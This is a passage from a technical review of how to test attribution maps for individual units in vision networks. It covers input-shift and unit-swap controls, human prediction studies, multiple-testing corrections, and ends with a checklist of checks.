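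Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a fully connected classifier of handwritten digits, representing the pixels once from 0 to 1 and once from −1 to 0:

| Method | Map after the shift |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Unchanged |
| Guided backpropagation | Unchanged |
| Gradient times input | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Unchanged |
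| LRP with a zero reference point | Changed |

They then added a checkerboard to every image instead of a constant, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. This time integrated gradients failed even with the black baseline. But this result seems to depend on how we define the baseline. If we also add the checkerboard to the baseline image, the difference between the baseline and the photograph stays the same, as do the gradients between them, so the map doesn't change. The baseline should therefore be a particular picture, preprocessed in the same way as the photograph, rather than an array of zeros.

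The test is easy to run on a hidden unit, but in a convolutional network we also have to change the padding from its usual zero to $m$, or units near the border will respond differently. Before comparing the maps, we should check that the shift hasn't changed the unit's activation, apart from rounding. Guided backpropagation passes the shift test and fails the randomisation test, so neither test can replace the other.

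### Swapping in another unit

The most direct control for a claim about one unit is to compare its map with that of another active channel in the same layer at the same position, as suggested earlier. If we keep the photograph and the method fixed, any difference between the maps must come from the units.

One way to judge whether the two units' maps differ enough is to compare that difference with the effect of a change that shouldn't matter much, such as using a blurred baseline instead of a black one. If the two units' maps correlate at 0.9 and one unit's maps under the two baselines correlate at 0.8, the choice of unit affects the map less than the choice of baseline does.

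Gu and colleagues made this comparison for eight active units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, where every unit's receptive field is the whole image. The photograph showed a collection of toys. LRP, mainly with the z⁺ rule, gave almost identical maps for all eight units. They then made a contrastive map for each unit by reversing the signs of the weights into it, computing a map for this opposite unit, and subtracting:

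$$
R_{\text{contrast}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{opposite}})
$$

The contrastive maps highlighted different toys for different units, including a lion, a gorilla and a panda. Gu and colleagues replaced a 9 × 9 patch at each map's highest point and measured the activation of all eight units each time. Activation often fell most in the unit whose map was used to place the patch.

The units responded differently to the edits, but their LRP maps were nearly identical, so the method was at fault. As described earlier, z⁺ maps become more alike with every layer they pass through.

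The contrastive maps did not separate every unit. Two of the eight marked the same part of a toy tiger, and Gu and colleagues found that many active units in the layer had the same explanation map. Two such units might detect the same thing, or one might detect the tiger's stripes and the other its orange colour. The maps can't distinguish these cases because they only mark places, and the edit can't because its patch removes the stripes and the colour together. To test this, we could turn the tiger grey without changing its stripes, or look for photographs on which only one of the units fires. If we find no such photograph in a large and varied collection, the units are probably near duplicates.

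The method could still cause some of the agreement. Subtracting two nearly identical maps leaves a small remainder, so small errors can easily move its highest point. Setting negative values to zero also hides inhibition. Gu and colleagues show these results for one photograph and only briefly remark that other units behaved similarly, so we can't tell how common shared maps are.

### Can people predict the unit?

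*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure whether people could predict the activations of intermediate layers. Ten people saw images that activated a GoogLeNet channel most and least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92 per cent of the time when the examples were photographs and 82 per cent when they were synthetic images generated to maximise or minimise the activation. Without examples, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy fell to 73 per cent with photographs and 65 per cent with synthetic images when they saw only one example. Experts did no better than other people.

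The new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range, which made the choice fairly easy. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task closer to what a unit map should help with. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a 90 × 90 square covered. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

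Across 323 crowd workers, accuracy was about 60 per cent without examples and 67 per cent with synthetic images. It was nearly the same with photographs or a mixture of the two as with synthetic images. In another condition, the researchers covered different positions in each example photograph to find its most important patch, then blurred the rest. This crude attribution map did not help measurably more than the ordinary photographs. People can often guess that covering the main object will matter, which helps explain the 60 per cent accuracy without examples.

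Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a much larger version of the task with two new photographs. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 units in nine networks. Accuracy was about 80 per cent with example photographs and lower with synthetic images. No newer network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Accuracy fell sharply when the new photographs produced less extreme activations, so an explanation based on the strongest activations may give readers little help with ordinary ones.

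These figures now look somewhat too favourable. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which contained almost no information about what activated it. People still scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on a vision transformer, presumably by using the least activating examples to rule out an answer. The original scores were 83 and 80 per cent, so the vision transformer comes out ahead once these baselines are subtracted.

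### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies still test synthetic images or collect opinions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that 174 people did the covered-square task with synthetic images made by different methods. The method affected their accuracy, but the units came from the output layer. In the user studies for *VITAL*, another way to generate images, people reported low confidence about intermediate units of ResNet-50. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 16 non-experts rated displays without knowing which came from single neurons and which from sparse autoencoder features. They rated the features as more interpretable, but their ratings don't show that they could predict anything from the displays.

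Colin and colleagues showed people attribution maps of hidden features. Each person saw a synthetic image and nine photographs with heatmaps. The researchers made the heatmaps by covering random parts of each photograph and recording the feature's response. People then clicked where they expected the feature to fire on a new photograph without a heatmap. In another task, people described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people, for sparse autoencoder features in six vision transformers.

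Median scores on the clicking task ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, to 86 for an ordinary supervised transformer. A click on a pixel with the heatmap's average value scores 50, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance, but random clicks wouldn't average exactly 50. If the average value lies at the 80th percentile of a heatmap, they would average about 35, although people who are guessing tend to click on objects rather than at random.

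Everyone in the study saw the heatmaps, so we don't know how much worse people would have done with the photographs alone. The correct answers also came from the same kind of heatmap, so a person could score well by learning its errors. Colin and colleagues checked this by rescoring the clicks with a different attribution method, and the networks' ranking stayed broadly the same.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) began with 21 people and showed them photographs with activation scores, not attributions, laid over each patch. The researchers excluded people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". Excluding them is reasonable for comparing the content of descriptions, but it would bias any estimate of how often people understand a feature.

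The earlier experiment on black image borders also tested attribution maps, but people judged a class prediction rather than a hidden unit. A direct test would give three groups the same example photographs. One group would see only the photographs, another would also see the unit's maps, and the third would also see maps of a different unit from the same layer. All three would then predict the unit's response to edited photographs, without seeing maps for those photographs. If the unit's own maps don't improve predictions more than the other unit's maps do, the information specific to the unit isn't helping the reader.

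### Choosing the units and images

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* used two of the most active features, one for bare branches and one for water. This kept the study to about 25 minutes per person, but we can't generalise from these two features to the others. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) instead drew a layer at random and then a unit within it, because choosing directly from all units would have favoured the later layers, which have more units. Borowski and colleagues compared random channels with hand-picked ones and found only a small difference that wasn't statistically significant. With ten participants, though, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

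As in the tests on edited images, we should use held-out photographs, and they should cover the full range of activations.

Testing many units also makes it likely that some will appear significant by chance. Suppose 30 people each answer one two-choice question about a unit. If they all guess, the chance of 20 or more correct answers is about 4.9 per cent, so 20 would normally count as significant. But if we test 84 units and everyone guesses on all of them, about four units will reach 20.

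The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent limit by the number of tests. With 84 units, this gives a limit of about 0.06 per cent, so a unit needs 25 correct answers out of 30. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/84, the next smallest with 0.05/83 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Zimmermann and colleagues used Holm's method in 2023 to compare networks, but their correction doesn't cover claims about a particular unit chosen from their data. Anyone who picks the best-scoring units should correct for all the units tested, or test the chosen ones again with new people and images.

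### Do the maps help in practice?

Critics object that researchers often judge attribution maps by how they look, and that the maps seldom help with practical tasks such as finding a fault in a network. They add that each map explains only one image, so we might learn as much by running the network on more images and seeing where it goes wrong.

Much of the evidence above supports them. An attribution map can still show a bird's outline after the network's weights have been destroyed, and the partly blurred photographs gave people no measurable advantage over ordinary ones. People's confidence is also a poor guide to their understanding. In Colin and colleagues' study, people were most confident about features from DINOv2, the network with the lowest score on the clicking task.

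A map can be useful for choosing experiments even if it is poor evidence by itself. If we divide a photograph into 49 squares, covering each one takes only 49 forward passes, so the map saves little work for one unit and one photograph. But covering every pair of squares takes another 1,176 passes, and a study may involve thousands of photographs and hundreds of channels. One backward pass per unit can narrow the possible edits to a short list worth trying. In the earlier example of the watermarked safe, researchers used attributions to find a channel, then used the channel to find watermarks in photographs of other classes, which didn't require them to trust the first map.

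Kim, Kim and colleagues tested gradient-based attributions in vision transformers. They used the attributions to select small groups of features, kept only those features active, and measured how much of the network's class score remained. In a supervised transformer, the selected groups scored 94.1 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent for random groups. Without a correction for noisy gradients, the selected groups scored only 74.2 per cent. The researchers also used the selected features to reduce a classifier's reliance on misleading correlations. These results are good evidence that attributions can guide a search, but they concern links between hidden features, and pixel maps may be less useful.

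### A checklist

Each check supports a different claim, so a study needs only the ones that match what it says about the unit.

| Check | Result to look for | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights into the unit, then the layers below | The signed map changes, on photographs with several objects | The map depends on what the network learned |
| Shift the input and adjust the biases, padding and baseline | The activation and the map stay the same | The map doesn't depend on how the pixels are represented |
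| Swap in another active unit at the same position | The maps differ, and removing each unit's region lowers that unit most | The map is specific to this unit |
| Edit regions of held-out photographs, with matched control regions | The measured changes follow the predicted ones | The named regions drove the unit |
| Have people predict the unit on new images, with and without the maps | The people who saw the unit's own maps do better | The maps help people understand the unit |
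| Repeat on randomly chosen units and correct for multiple tests | The result holds for most units, including those that look unclear | The method works across the layer |
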